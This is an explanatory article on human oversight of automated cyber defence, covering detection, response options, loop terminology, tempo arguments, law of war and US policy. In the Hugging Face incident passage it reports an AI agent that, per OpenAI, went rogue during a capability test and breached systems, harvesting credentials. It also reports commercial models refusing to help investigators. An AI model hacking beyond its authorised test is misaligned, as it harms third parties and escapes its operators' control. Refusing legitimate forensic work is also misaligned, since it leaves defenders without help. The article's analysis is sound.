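# Human Oversight in Machine-Speed Cyber Conflict

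## How cyber attacks are detected and answered, and where people decide

Human oversight in cyber conflict is the control people keep over the software that detects and answers attacks on computer networks. Defenders have relied on software to spot attacks for decades, because a large network generates far more activity than anyone could read. A newer question is how much the software should do in response, such as cutting off a machine or blocking traffic, before a person has looked at the evidence. This question has become pressing because attackers now use AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools. These agents carry out many steps towards a goal on their own and can keep working through a night or a weekend. Some specialists conclude that defensive software must be free to respond at once. Others want a person to approve every serious action, while some want people to set limits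 in advance and let the software act within them. Sceptics reply that the speed of attacks is overstated and that defenders usually have time to think.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens between a break-in and recovery, and on which parts of that process people already handle.

### One intrusion, from first access to recovery

Most large organisations have a security operations centre, the team that watches the networks and handles alerts. Its tools record events, such as a login or the start of a program. Some tools sit on individual computers, and a central system gathers all the records and looks for connections. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of central systems that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. People in the centre mostly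 see what software has already picked out. Junior analysts make a first pass through the alerts, more senior ones investigate, and the most experienced hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed.

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) outlines the events. The dates and counts here come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze of the longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. The agent planted a malicious dataset, and the company's servers ran the attacker's code when they processed it. The agent then collected credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems) and used them to move further in. The campaign lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about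 17,600 actions, 44 per cent of them on one Saturday.

Several monitoring tools detected parts of the attack as it happened, but according to noze, nothing raised the priority of their signals or combined them while the attack was running. Hugging Face credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security signals, and to the links between those signals. The two accounts are consistent if the links emerged late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost time because of the weekend.

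Once software has raised a serious alert, the usual procedure puts a person in charge. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, makes incident handlers responsible for verifying that an attack has occurred. The organisation declares an incident if the activity meets criteria it wrote beforehand. Handlers then judge how urgent the case is and choose between stopping the attacker quickly and watching longer to learn more. At Hugging Face, the security team cut network access, and the attacker's last recorded action came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July.

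Software again did most of the work of establishing what the agent had done. Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial AI models that staff tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff decided to switch to a model that they could run on the company's own machines.

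Staff did most of the recovery work. They closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the break-in to the police. NIST also treats the timing of recovery as a judgement, because restoring a system can interrupt the business that depends on it.

The hand-over from software to person can also fail completely. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, investigated a break-in at another federal agency that did not review its alerts continuously. The intruders got in on 11 July 2024, and four days later a detection tool flagged one of their programs. Nobody saw the alert, and according to CISA's advisory the intrusion went unnoticed for three weeks.

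### Three ways of detecting an attack

The oldest detection method compares activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. A signature may be the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, or a sequence of behaviour such as a document that opens and then starts a command program. Matching is fast, and analysts can read the rule that triggered an alert, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Signatures that cover behaviour miss fewer of these, because new attackers often use old methods. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic, a company that sells detection software, reported that its existing rules covered the types of behaviour involved. However, Elastic was working from a published account of the attack, which is easier than catching one live.

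Anomaly detection software learns from past records what is normal on the defender's systems and flags departures from it. DeepLog, a 2017 system that Ndichu and colleagues describe, uses a neural network to predict each entry in a computer's log from the ones before it, and flags entries that do not fit the prediction. On two public collections of logs, about 95 per cent of its flags were correct and it caught at least 96 per cent of the anomalies. A method like this can detect an attack that no one has seen before, but unusual activity is often innocent. A detector produces a false positive if, for example, it labels an accountant's midnight login before a tax deadline an attack.

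Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a more recent addition and are mostly used to sort and connect signals from other tools. Suppose one server reports a run of failed logins, another reports a new administrator account, and a third reports an unusually large upload. Each alert might wait in a queue for hours. A language model can read them together with the surrounding records, propose that they belong to one intrusion, and write the analyst a summary with suggested next steps. The proposal may be wrong, since a fluent summary can link unrelated events.

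Analysts use these models more modestly than the marketing suggests. Ndichu and colleagues report a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation put 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31 per cent, concerned understanding or writing computer commands. The analysts used the answers to make sense of evidence and made the serious decisions themselves. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is a better guide to working habits than to what current models can do. The survey concluded in May 2026 that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

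### What a defender can do about it

An alert changes nothing on the network, but every other response causes some disruption, and how much depends heavily on whether the defender can undo it. An action is reversible if the organisation can undo it within a time it can tolerate, so an hour's disconnection may be reversible for an office laptop but irreversible for a hospital system. The table lists the main responses in rough order of consequence.

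| Response | Effect | Reversible? | Reach beyond the defender's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person receives a warning | Nothing to undo | None |
| Throttle | Traffic or login attempts slow down | Yes, by lifting the limit | Outside users may notice a slower service |
| Isolate a machine | The machine loses contact with the network | Usually, though work lost meanwhile stays lost | Little, unless outsiders depend on the machine |
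| Revoke credentials | Passwords, keys or tokens stop working | Only by issuing new ones, which can take days across a large company | Partners and customers who rely on them lose access |
| Block traffic from outside | The network refuses connections from chosen addresses | Yes, by lifting the block | Innocent users at the same addresses lose access |
| Act on someone else's network | The defender enters, disrupts or disables outside systems | Often not | The whole effect falls on others |

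NIST's guide suggests that organisations consider letting security tools act on their own to quarantine malicious files, move an infected computer to an isolated repair network, or halt an infected program. These are automatic responses, meaning defensive actions that software selects or starts without asking a person at that moment. The guide also suggests authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to act for the victim in certain cases, such as a flood of traffic large enough to knock a service offline. Handlers should still be able to choose containment measures manually, and an organisation's leaders may reserve for themselves the biggest steps, such as shutting down a critical service.

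The order in the table fits an ordinary office network better than it fits infrastructure. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid, where software might have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Isolating the substation could disrupt a neighbouring operator, possibly in another country, whereas isolation in an office network has fairly local effects.

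Waiting to act also has risks. Some organisations steer an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off decoy environment, to watch what they do. NIST warns that the attacker may use the delay to break into other systems, and advises the response team to talk to its lawyers before trying this. Considerations like these lead Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), to adopt the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a defender who wants to disconnect the payroll server on payday needs the agreement of people who don't work in security.

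Acting on someone else's network, often called hacking back, can typically expose a company to prosecution. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 would have given victims a legal defence if they first notified the FBI and waited for an acknowledgement. Hacking back can also affect uninvolved people. The agent that broke into Hugging Face received its instructions through public internet services, so a strike against the source of those instructions would have hit services that other people were using.

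### Loops, automation and autonomy

Discussions of oversight usually sort systems by where the person stands in relation to the action.

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. For example, when software flags an administrator's password as stolen, it recommends revoking the password and does so only after an analyst clicks "approve".

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, software slows a suspicious stream of traffic, and an engineer who recognises it as a scheduled backup removes the limit.

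With a **human out of the loop**, the system's action takes effect before anyone can step in. For example, antivirus software quarantines a file the instant a user opens it, and the analyst reads about it later.

Published usage is looser than these definitions. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for AI agents that carry out defined tasks on their own and involve analysts only in exceptional cases, which the definitions above would mostly class as human on the loop. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, counts any point at which a person could veto the result, including a later review, as a human in the loop. A supplier's promise of a human in the loop could therefore mean that someone approves every action, or only that someone skims a list at the end of the week. The same system can also have a human on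 the loop in the afternoon and out of the loop at night, if nobody is watching the screen then.

Automation and autonomy differ in how the software arrives at an action, which is a separate question from whether a person approves it. An automated system follows a fixed rule, while an autonomous system chooses among responses. If a suspicious login comes from an engineer's laptop, an automated system with a rule to disable the account does so every time. An autonomous system might consider both the strength of the evidence and the fact that the engineer is repairing an outage, then isolate the laptop but leave the account active. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish the two by who holds the authority to decide. People choose an automated system's response when they write its rule, but for an autonomous system they set the range of permitted actions and the system picks one.

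Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, argues that an autonomous system must also adapt to situations its designers never programmed. His scale runs from level 0, where a person works without any tools, to level 5, where AI handles every security task in all conditions. In June 2025 he placed the most advanced systems at level 3 or 4. One of his examples is XBOW, an AI system that searches for security holes, which its makers advertised as fully autonomous even though their own staff checked its reports before submitting them. He worries that buyers who believe such a label will reduce supervision where the system needs it.

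By Hugging Face's account, an autonomous AI system carried out the whole of the July 2026 intrusion. Defence seems less advanced. Yazdinejad and colleagues wrote in the same month that defensive systems which choose their own responses without real-time human intervention were still largely conceptual or at an early stage. Products are moving in that direction, though. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the general release of an agent that contains high-confidence threats to user accounts by itself. If the agent always responds by locking the account, it is automated rather than autonomous.

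Whether a system is automated or autonomous is a separate question from whether a human is in the loop. Antivirus quarantine is automated with no human in the loop, while an AI agent that picks a response and then asks permission is autonomous with a human in the loop. Removing the approval step is what eliminates the wait for a person. A fixed rule can be as fast as any agent, so autonomy has to be justified by better choices when circumstances vary.

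### Three separate judgements

"Identifying an attack" involves at least two judgements. Recognition is the judgement that activity on a network is an attack, and attribution is the judgement of who carried it out and who is responsible. Soon afterwards, someone usually has to decide what to do.

The Hugging Face case shows the difference between detecting an attack and identifying the attacker. The company had recognised the attack and cut the intruder off by 13 July, but when it went public on 16 July it still did not know which AI model had powered the attacker. On 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their abilities. A defender who had inferred from the scale of the operation that a hostile government was responsible would have been wrong. Nothing the company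 did to contain the attack depended on knowing the culprit, and the same is true of most of the responses in the table. Acting on someone else's network is the exception, because the defender has to know whose network it is and what part its owner played.

In a company, analysts and incident handlers judge whether an attack is under way, and handlers choose the ordinary containment steps. Senior managers get involved when the response would halt business operations. Often nobody in the company is responsible for attribution. The company may hire forensic specialists or pass its evidence to the police, but it can usually fix the vulnerability without identifying the attacker.

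A national cyber agency normally deals with attacks on other organisations' networks, so the network's owner generally carries out the response, on the agency's advice or sometimes on its orders. In the 2024 case, the victim's own tool raised the alerts, and CISA arrived afterwards to help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* reports that the victim's untested response plan, which gave outsiders no quick way to get access, hampered CISA's work. For attribution, a national agency's analysts supply technical evidence, intelligence services add their own, and ministers or their equivalents decide whether to accuse another state publicly.

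A military command defends its own networks much as a company does, with operators who recognise attacks and contain them under standing orders. Its intelligence staff assess who is responsible. The commander can make many of the decisions about defending these networks, but an operation on a foreign network usually needs approval from higher up, often from political leaders. The arrangements differ by country, and governments keep many of them secret.

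## The case for letting machines respond without waiting for a person

In May 2026 The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, ran an opinion essay that based its argument on tempo, meaning how quickly each side can act and then act again. It uses a model that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed from his study of air combat. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what this means, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before the opponent has understood it, so the opponent ends up responding to a situation that no longer exists.

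In a security operations centre, observing means collecting records and alerts, and orienting means working out whether they add up to an intrusion. According to the essay, AI can shrink both steps to almost nothing but cannot speed up the person who decides. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting the evidence takes 40 minutes, interpreting it takes 15, approving a response takes five, and carrying it out takes no time, so the cycle lasts an hour. If AI cuts the first two steps to a second each, the cycle falls to just over five minutes, and no further improvement in the software can bring it below five. An attacker whose software completes the cycle in two seconds could repeat it 150 times while the defender approves one action.

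The author therefore describes the human as "in this configuration, the limitation" and the review step as "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". A blunter commentary from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics, describes a "latency trap" in which a defender takes 20 minutes to approve isolating a server or revoking a token, and calls that delay "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker.

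However, removing the person is only one way to speed up the decision. A cyber operator with 20 years' experience, writing in the defence journal War on the Rocks, blames US Cyber Command's slowness on an organisation built for patient intelligence work and proposes, among other remedies, pushing authority down to the people who can use it. If most of a 20-minute approval is spent finding a manager, letting the analyst on duty decide would save most of that time.

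### A queue that people cannot clear

Defenders would have too many alerts to review even if their opponents were slow. A hypothetical security operations centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and has ten analysts, who each work one eight-hour shift and spend ten minutes on an alert. Each analyst can review 48 alerts, so the team reviews 480 and leaves 9,520 unread. To review every alert, the centre would need 209 analysts, or the existing ten could spend only 29 seconds on each.

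Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 alerts come from real attacks. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they will read about one of the 20 on an average day. If software ranks the alerts first and places 18 of the 20 among the top 480, the analysts will read all 18 with no extra staff. This is a strong reason to sort alerts automatically, but a person can still approve every action that follows.

The case for automatic containment also assumes that waiting does harm. If all ten analysts work the day shift, an alert that arrives just after they leave waits 16 hours, and an intruder can do a lot in that time. But if software isolates an office laptop by mistake, its owner might lose a morning's work. When delay is dangerous and a mistake would be minor and reversible, it makes sense for software to contain the machine first and for an analyst to check afterwards.

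Nothing in the example supports striking back automatically. An alert that nobody has read is poor grounds for attacking someone else's network. The analysts run short of time because they make thousands of small judgements, and few of their decisions concern retaliation. Even if all 20 real attacks raised the question of a counter-strike, the team's 4,800 working minutes would allow four hours for each if software handled the rest of the queue. Some armed forces want to go further. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* that documents show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Supporters of that step need an argument other than the number of unread alerts.

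### When no approval could arrive in time

The tempo argument compares the speed of two sides, but Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a problem that can arise even without a fast opponent. This "governance latency gap" occurs when a system can operate safely only if something acts faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action.

The gap exists whenever *D* < *A*, where *D* is the time between the first sign of trouble and damage that the operator cannot accept, and *A* is the time that the quickest proper approval takes. In the substation example, *D* is a matter of milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. A rule that requires approval cannot protect anyone in that situation because the damage is done before a person could decide, so insisting on the rule in effect means choosing to accept the damage.

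A household circuit breaker cuts the current during a fault without waiting for approval, because a person would react too slowly. The breaker follows a fixed rule, so the gap between machine and human speed supports automation but is not enough on its own to support autonomy.

Yazdinejad and colleagues offer a hypothetical case and do not measure how often cyber attacks create such a gap. In their scenario, defensive software detects malicious commands aimed at protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty electrical equipment. Within milliseconds it cuts off parts of the data network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. They do not establish that such an attack would do its damage in milliseconds rather than minutes. Even in this example, which best suits automatic response, they say current practice would typically confine the software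 to the data network. A person would need to authorise actions with direct physical consequences, such as changing a relay's protective logic or physically switching equipment.

Nobody approves each response in this scenario, so it is harder to say who is answerable if one cuts off a neighbor's power. Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that accountability has to move to the people who design and deploy the system, because those people decided in advance what it could do.

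### Traffic floods as a precedent

Network operators already let software respond without a person's approval to one large category of attack, distributed denial of service. In these attacks, many devices send traffic to a target at once until it can no longer serve its ordinary users. Filtering software identifies features that the attack traffic shares, discards whatever matches, and lets the rest through.

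Cloudflare (2026), a company whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, stopped 18.2 million floods aimed at the network layer between July and September 2026 without human intervention, an average of one every 0.44 seconds. Of these, 96 per cent ended in under ten minutes. Some 98 per cent stayed below one gigabit per second, which is still more than enough to overwhelm a server or website, while 251 exceeded 1,000 gigabits per second. In its report for the first half of the year, Cloudflare describes record-breaking floods that lasted 35 seconds. It concludes that there is "no practical window for human intervention", and that even a short burst can disrupt services for hours or days.

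Cloudflare sells this protection and has an interest in the conclusion, but its staff could not approve two filters a second. Some of the attacks it counted do leave time for people. Four per cent of the 18.2 million floods, or more than 700,000, lasted ten minutes or longer, and one ran for almost 50 hours. In these longer floods, the filter can start automatically and an engineer can adjust it later, so a human is on the loop for long floods and out of the loop for short ones.

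Filtering is a good precedent for containment because its risks are modest. A large flood is fairly easy to recognise by its volume, whereas an intruder using a stolen password may look like any other employee. A bad filter shuts out some legitimate visitors until someone lifts it. The defender also does not need to know who sent the traffic. In one common technique, attackers forge the victim's address on small queries to ordinary public servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. Discarding the replies does not harm the servers, but an automatic counter-attack on the apparent senders would hit machines whose owners had no part in the attack.

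### What governments now say

Governments have endorsed the use of AI agents in defence, though their published commitments are vaguer than the tempo argument. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026), the White House promises to adopt agentic AI quickly in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It also plans to use AI to defend federal networks and to detect, divert and deceive attackers.

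The strategy also commits the administration to offensive operations and to incentives for private companies to disrupt adversaries' networks, so "disruption" may well cover action outside the defender's own systems. The strategy contains no rule about when a person must approve an action and does not make clear whether an AI agent could launch a strike alone. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has since sounded more cautious. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that he urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents they use in critical infrastructure.

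The cyber agency heads of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a warning on 22 June. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predict that frontier models, the most capable AI models, will transform both attack and defence, on a timeline that is "not years, it is months". They advise organisations to use AI to watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster, and to contain break-ins quickly. Most of their practical advice is familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching sooner and tightening access. They do not ask anyone to take people out of decisions. Three months later, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much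 more than defenders*.

Military leaders come closer to the tempo argument. In April the US Army held a wargame with executives from 14 technology companies, set during a Pacific crisis in 2027. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, asking how AI could free defenders from being "limited by human speed". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the right degree of human involvement might differ between peace and war. Eubank's staff began work on a scale of acceptable risk for AI agents. The exercise was a discussion rather than a detailed simulation, and its scenario included an attacker who was arguably too fast for human defenders, so it could show how officers and executives would respond to such an attacker but not how likely one is.

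By October, practice had not moved as far. Eubank told an Army conference that all of the command's work with agents still had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said an agent could finish work in two days that had taken a support analyst six months. If so, the command gained most of that speed without giving up human approval.

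### How much the argument covers

Most advocates of faster response make narrower claims than their slogans suggest. The Cipher Brief essay would keep people making most defence decisions and argues for automated response only where the difference in speed determines the outcome. It treats cyber defence as the easier case because failure usually means a compromised network rather than a destroyed building. The essay distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. It also concedes that, for most autonomous systems now in use or under consideration, nobody has gathered the evidence that would justify trusting them.

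Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, makes a similar argument in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks slowing machines to human speed "simply concedes the tempo advantage" to an enemy who won't do the same. Yet he would make a system pause before any high-stakes action and cancel the action if authorisation does not arrive in time. Lethal strikes, and any others that risk irreversible harm, would need a person's explicit approval.

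In March 2026 Axios reported that Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, foresees a future with AI agents on the front lines and humans no longer in the loop. He was starting an AI security company at the time, and predicting that defenders will take humans out of the loop doesn't show that they should.

Even the restrained version can rely too heavily on an opponent's speed at one task. The Cipher Brief's main evidence is an industry tracker of the average time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure, which fell below a day in 2026. That is a good reason to patch faster, but it doesn't measure how long an intruder then needs to find and damage something valuable, which is the time a defender has to approve containment. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, lasted five days. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) goes further and applies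 the phrase "machine speed" to only a very small subset of attacks.

The case for responding without waiting for a person is weakest for retaliation. Once the defender has cut an intruder off, a counter-strike no longer has to come before the intruder's next step. Attackers soon abandon the servers they use, so a strike delayed for approval may come too late, but that risk has to be weighed against the chance that a faster strike hits someone else's server.

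## The case for a human decision before serious action

People who want a human in the loop mostly want one for serious actions, not for every blocked address. An action is serious if the defender cannot undo it in time or if it harms people outside the defender's own network. A strike on a foreign server usually qualifies, and so does disconnecting a hospital's drug records.

Supporters of requiring human approval before serious action give three reasons. The law of war requires judgements about targets and harm that software should not make alone, someone must be accountable for the result, and a person who is asked for permission can refuse it. The reasons differ in how close to the action the person has to be.

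### Judging targets and weighing harm

In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to cyber operations as it does to bombing. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, not on civilians or civilian property. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

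Suppose an enemy unit rents space on a commercial server and uses it to control malware, while a clinic keeps its appointments on the same server. Software can probably establish that the malware's commands came from the server. But the server is a military objective only if disabling it would bring a definite advantage at the time, and the unit may have moved elsewhere an hour ago. The commander would then have to weigh interrupting the malware for an afternoon against the clinic's lost appointments. The two cannot be measured on the same scale, and the value of the interruption depends on what else the commander has planned.

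The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this law, sees a similar problem with physical weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon might strike it after the soldiers have left. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and this would rule out most of the servers that attackers use.

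Lawyers disagree about how far these rules reach in cyberspace. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe one such dispute in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. The experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a leading guide to international law on cyber operations, could not agree whether an operation that disables a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack. If it does not, distinction and proportionality constrain it much less.

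None of this shows that people judge well, since a tired officer might overlook the clinic and software might find it by checking what else the server does. The better legal argument is about who owes the duty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, includes an agreed line that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A person therefore has to make the judgement, but may be able to make it early. A commander could decide on Monday that a certain type of enemy radar will be a lawful target all week. Nobody could sensibly do that for the rented server, so the law supports last-minute approval mainly where a target's use can change quickly.

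Outside armed conflict, a state that wants to hit back usually has to justify its action as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state may direct countermeasures only at the state responsible. It must first call on that state to stop and, unless the matter is urgent, must also give notice and offer to negotiate. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a legal paper, examines whether states could lawfully use software that works without real-time human intervention to take countermeasures. Software could send the demand to stop, but the demand serves little purpose if the other government has no time to comply.

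### Who answers for what the machine did

If a military command releases an AI agent to disable an enemy supply network and the agent also shuts down a hospital, the shutdown is fairly clearly the state's conduct, though people often worry that nobody would be responsible. Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of a state's organs, including a military command, is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues point out that this does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the action. Under Article 7, the state is still responsible if its organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so a government could not easily escape responsibility by saying that the agent went beyond its orders. It could still argue separately that the shutdown broke no rule.

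It is harder to hold a state responsible when it works through a private group. Article 8 then requires that the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard in a 1986 case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua. Financing, organising and equipping the rebels was not enough, and neither was helping to select their targets. Autonomy doesn't much change this old difficulty. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous cyber operations, so lawyers have to work from general rules like these. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a 2021 volume that Liivoja and Väljataga edited for NATO's cyber defence centre, takes this approach.

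Autonomy makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge. In the example, the programmer may never have heard of the hospital, the operator didn't choose it, and the commander approved an operation against something else. Each could truthfully say that they had not meant to harm patients. Commanders can be held responsible for failing to control subordinates, but that doctrine developed around human subordinates who commit crimes of their own. If an officer had to approve the hospital's system as a target, at least one person would have known that the hospital was about to be attacked.

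State responsibility may be enough to compensate the hospital, but it is a less satisfactory way to deter careless officers, since the state pays and the officers may not. Deterrence therefore has to be the main justification for requiring individual approval.

### Meaningful human control

A person can also approve an action without knowing much about it. Someone who sees an address and a score of 94 per cent on a screen and clicks a button has technically made the decision. Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude this kind of formality. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. It became a central theme of UN discussions within a year, though it still has no agreed definition.

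*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own.

The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a hospital's managers would never disconnect a ventilator to save a database. Containment software tracks that reason if it recognises ventilators and leaves them connected. It fails if it treats every infected device alike, even if no ventilator has yet been infected.

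The **tracing** condition requires that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. The condition fails if the only person who approved the containment software was a purchasing manager who had read nothing about it except the brochure.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Software that isolates laptops by itself could meet both if it responds to the right reasons and a competent person is responsible for it, and a system with a human in the loop could still fail both. This account therefore supports case-by-case approval less than its name suggests, and it is equally compatible with limits set in advance. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes took a stricter view in a 2016 briefing for Article 36, which Nayak and colleagues summarise as a test of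 deliberate human judgement over each engagement. Merel Ekelhof, whom they also cite, replied in 2019 that military control is spread across the whole process of choosing and checking targets, rather than concentrated in the decision to fire.

The stricter view is more persuasive when designers cannot foresee the relevant reasons. A company can program its software to account for ventilators, but it is much harder to list everything that might make a strike on a foreign network a bad idea.

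### The chance to hold back

In 2003, US officials planned a cyber attack to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple Iraq's financial system before the invasion. John Markoff and Thom Shanker reported in The New York Times in 2009 that the planners were confident it would work. The administration never approved it, because officials feared the damage would spread to banks in other countries.

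Human approval is valuable before serious action because the person can consider reasons from outside the operation. A minister may know that diplomats are close to a deal, or that an ally is using the same server to collect intelligence. Software could also hold back, but only for reasons that somebody had given it or that it could find in its data. Governments may also have agreements meant to prevent escalation, which are of little use if nobody has time to invoke them.

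If a strike requires both a recommendation from software and a minister's approval, the approval rule can only reduce the number of strikes. People can be rasher than machines, and an angry minister might want a strike that a cautious program would reject, but under this rule the minister could not order it alone. Having fewer strikes is an advantage when a mistaken strike is worse than a missed one. The same argument is weak for isolating an office laptop, because isolating one by mistake usually does less harm than failing to isolate an infected one.

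### Weapons rules that leave cyber out

The best-known US rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, has excluded autonomous cyberspace capabilities both in its original 2012 version and in its January 2023 revision. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Malware that chose which radar to disable would not need the senior review normally required for a missile that chose which radar to destroy, although other legal reviews and approvals for cyber operations could still apply.

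The directive does not require a human in the loop, even for missiles, though people often describe it that way. It also exempts some supervised systems from the senior review, such as those that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles when there is too little time for ordinary decisions. So the Pentagon has long accepted automatic response in a narrow class of urgent, local defence.

International talks have left a similar gap. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years' work. According to the group's December 2025 draft, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and make sure people can switch them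 off in time. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful".

Some governments read even this wording narrowly. According to a UN transcript of the September session, Turkey's delegate insisted that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A week later, at a preparatory meeting, Russia similarly said that human control matters but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to a transcript filed under the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

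The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate because the convention works by consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

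It is unclear whether such an instrument would cover cyber operations, which the December draft does not mention. The draft describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, and it includes systems that damage objects without killing anyone. Malware that selects its own targets could fit that description if states accept that code can be a weapon. States do not seem to have had malware much in mind, however. The UN's disarmament research institute prepared a field manual for delegates with scenarios covering air, land and sea, according to the event listing from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States mostly discuss cyber operations in a separate UN process.

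### Rules that name who decides

The approval rules that exist for cyber operations come from national governments. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in October 2012 and The Guardian published after a leak the following year, required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life, serious damage to property or the economy, or retaliation against the United States. If there was no time to obtain that approval, the defence secretary, or another agency head with the right authority, could order defensive action against an imminent threat or a continuing attack.

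Donald Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The government classified the text, so outsiders know it mainly from officials' descriptions. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The change was meant to speed up decisions that had involved long consultations between agencies. It is another example of gaining speed by moving the decision to a different person rather than to software.

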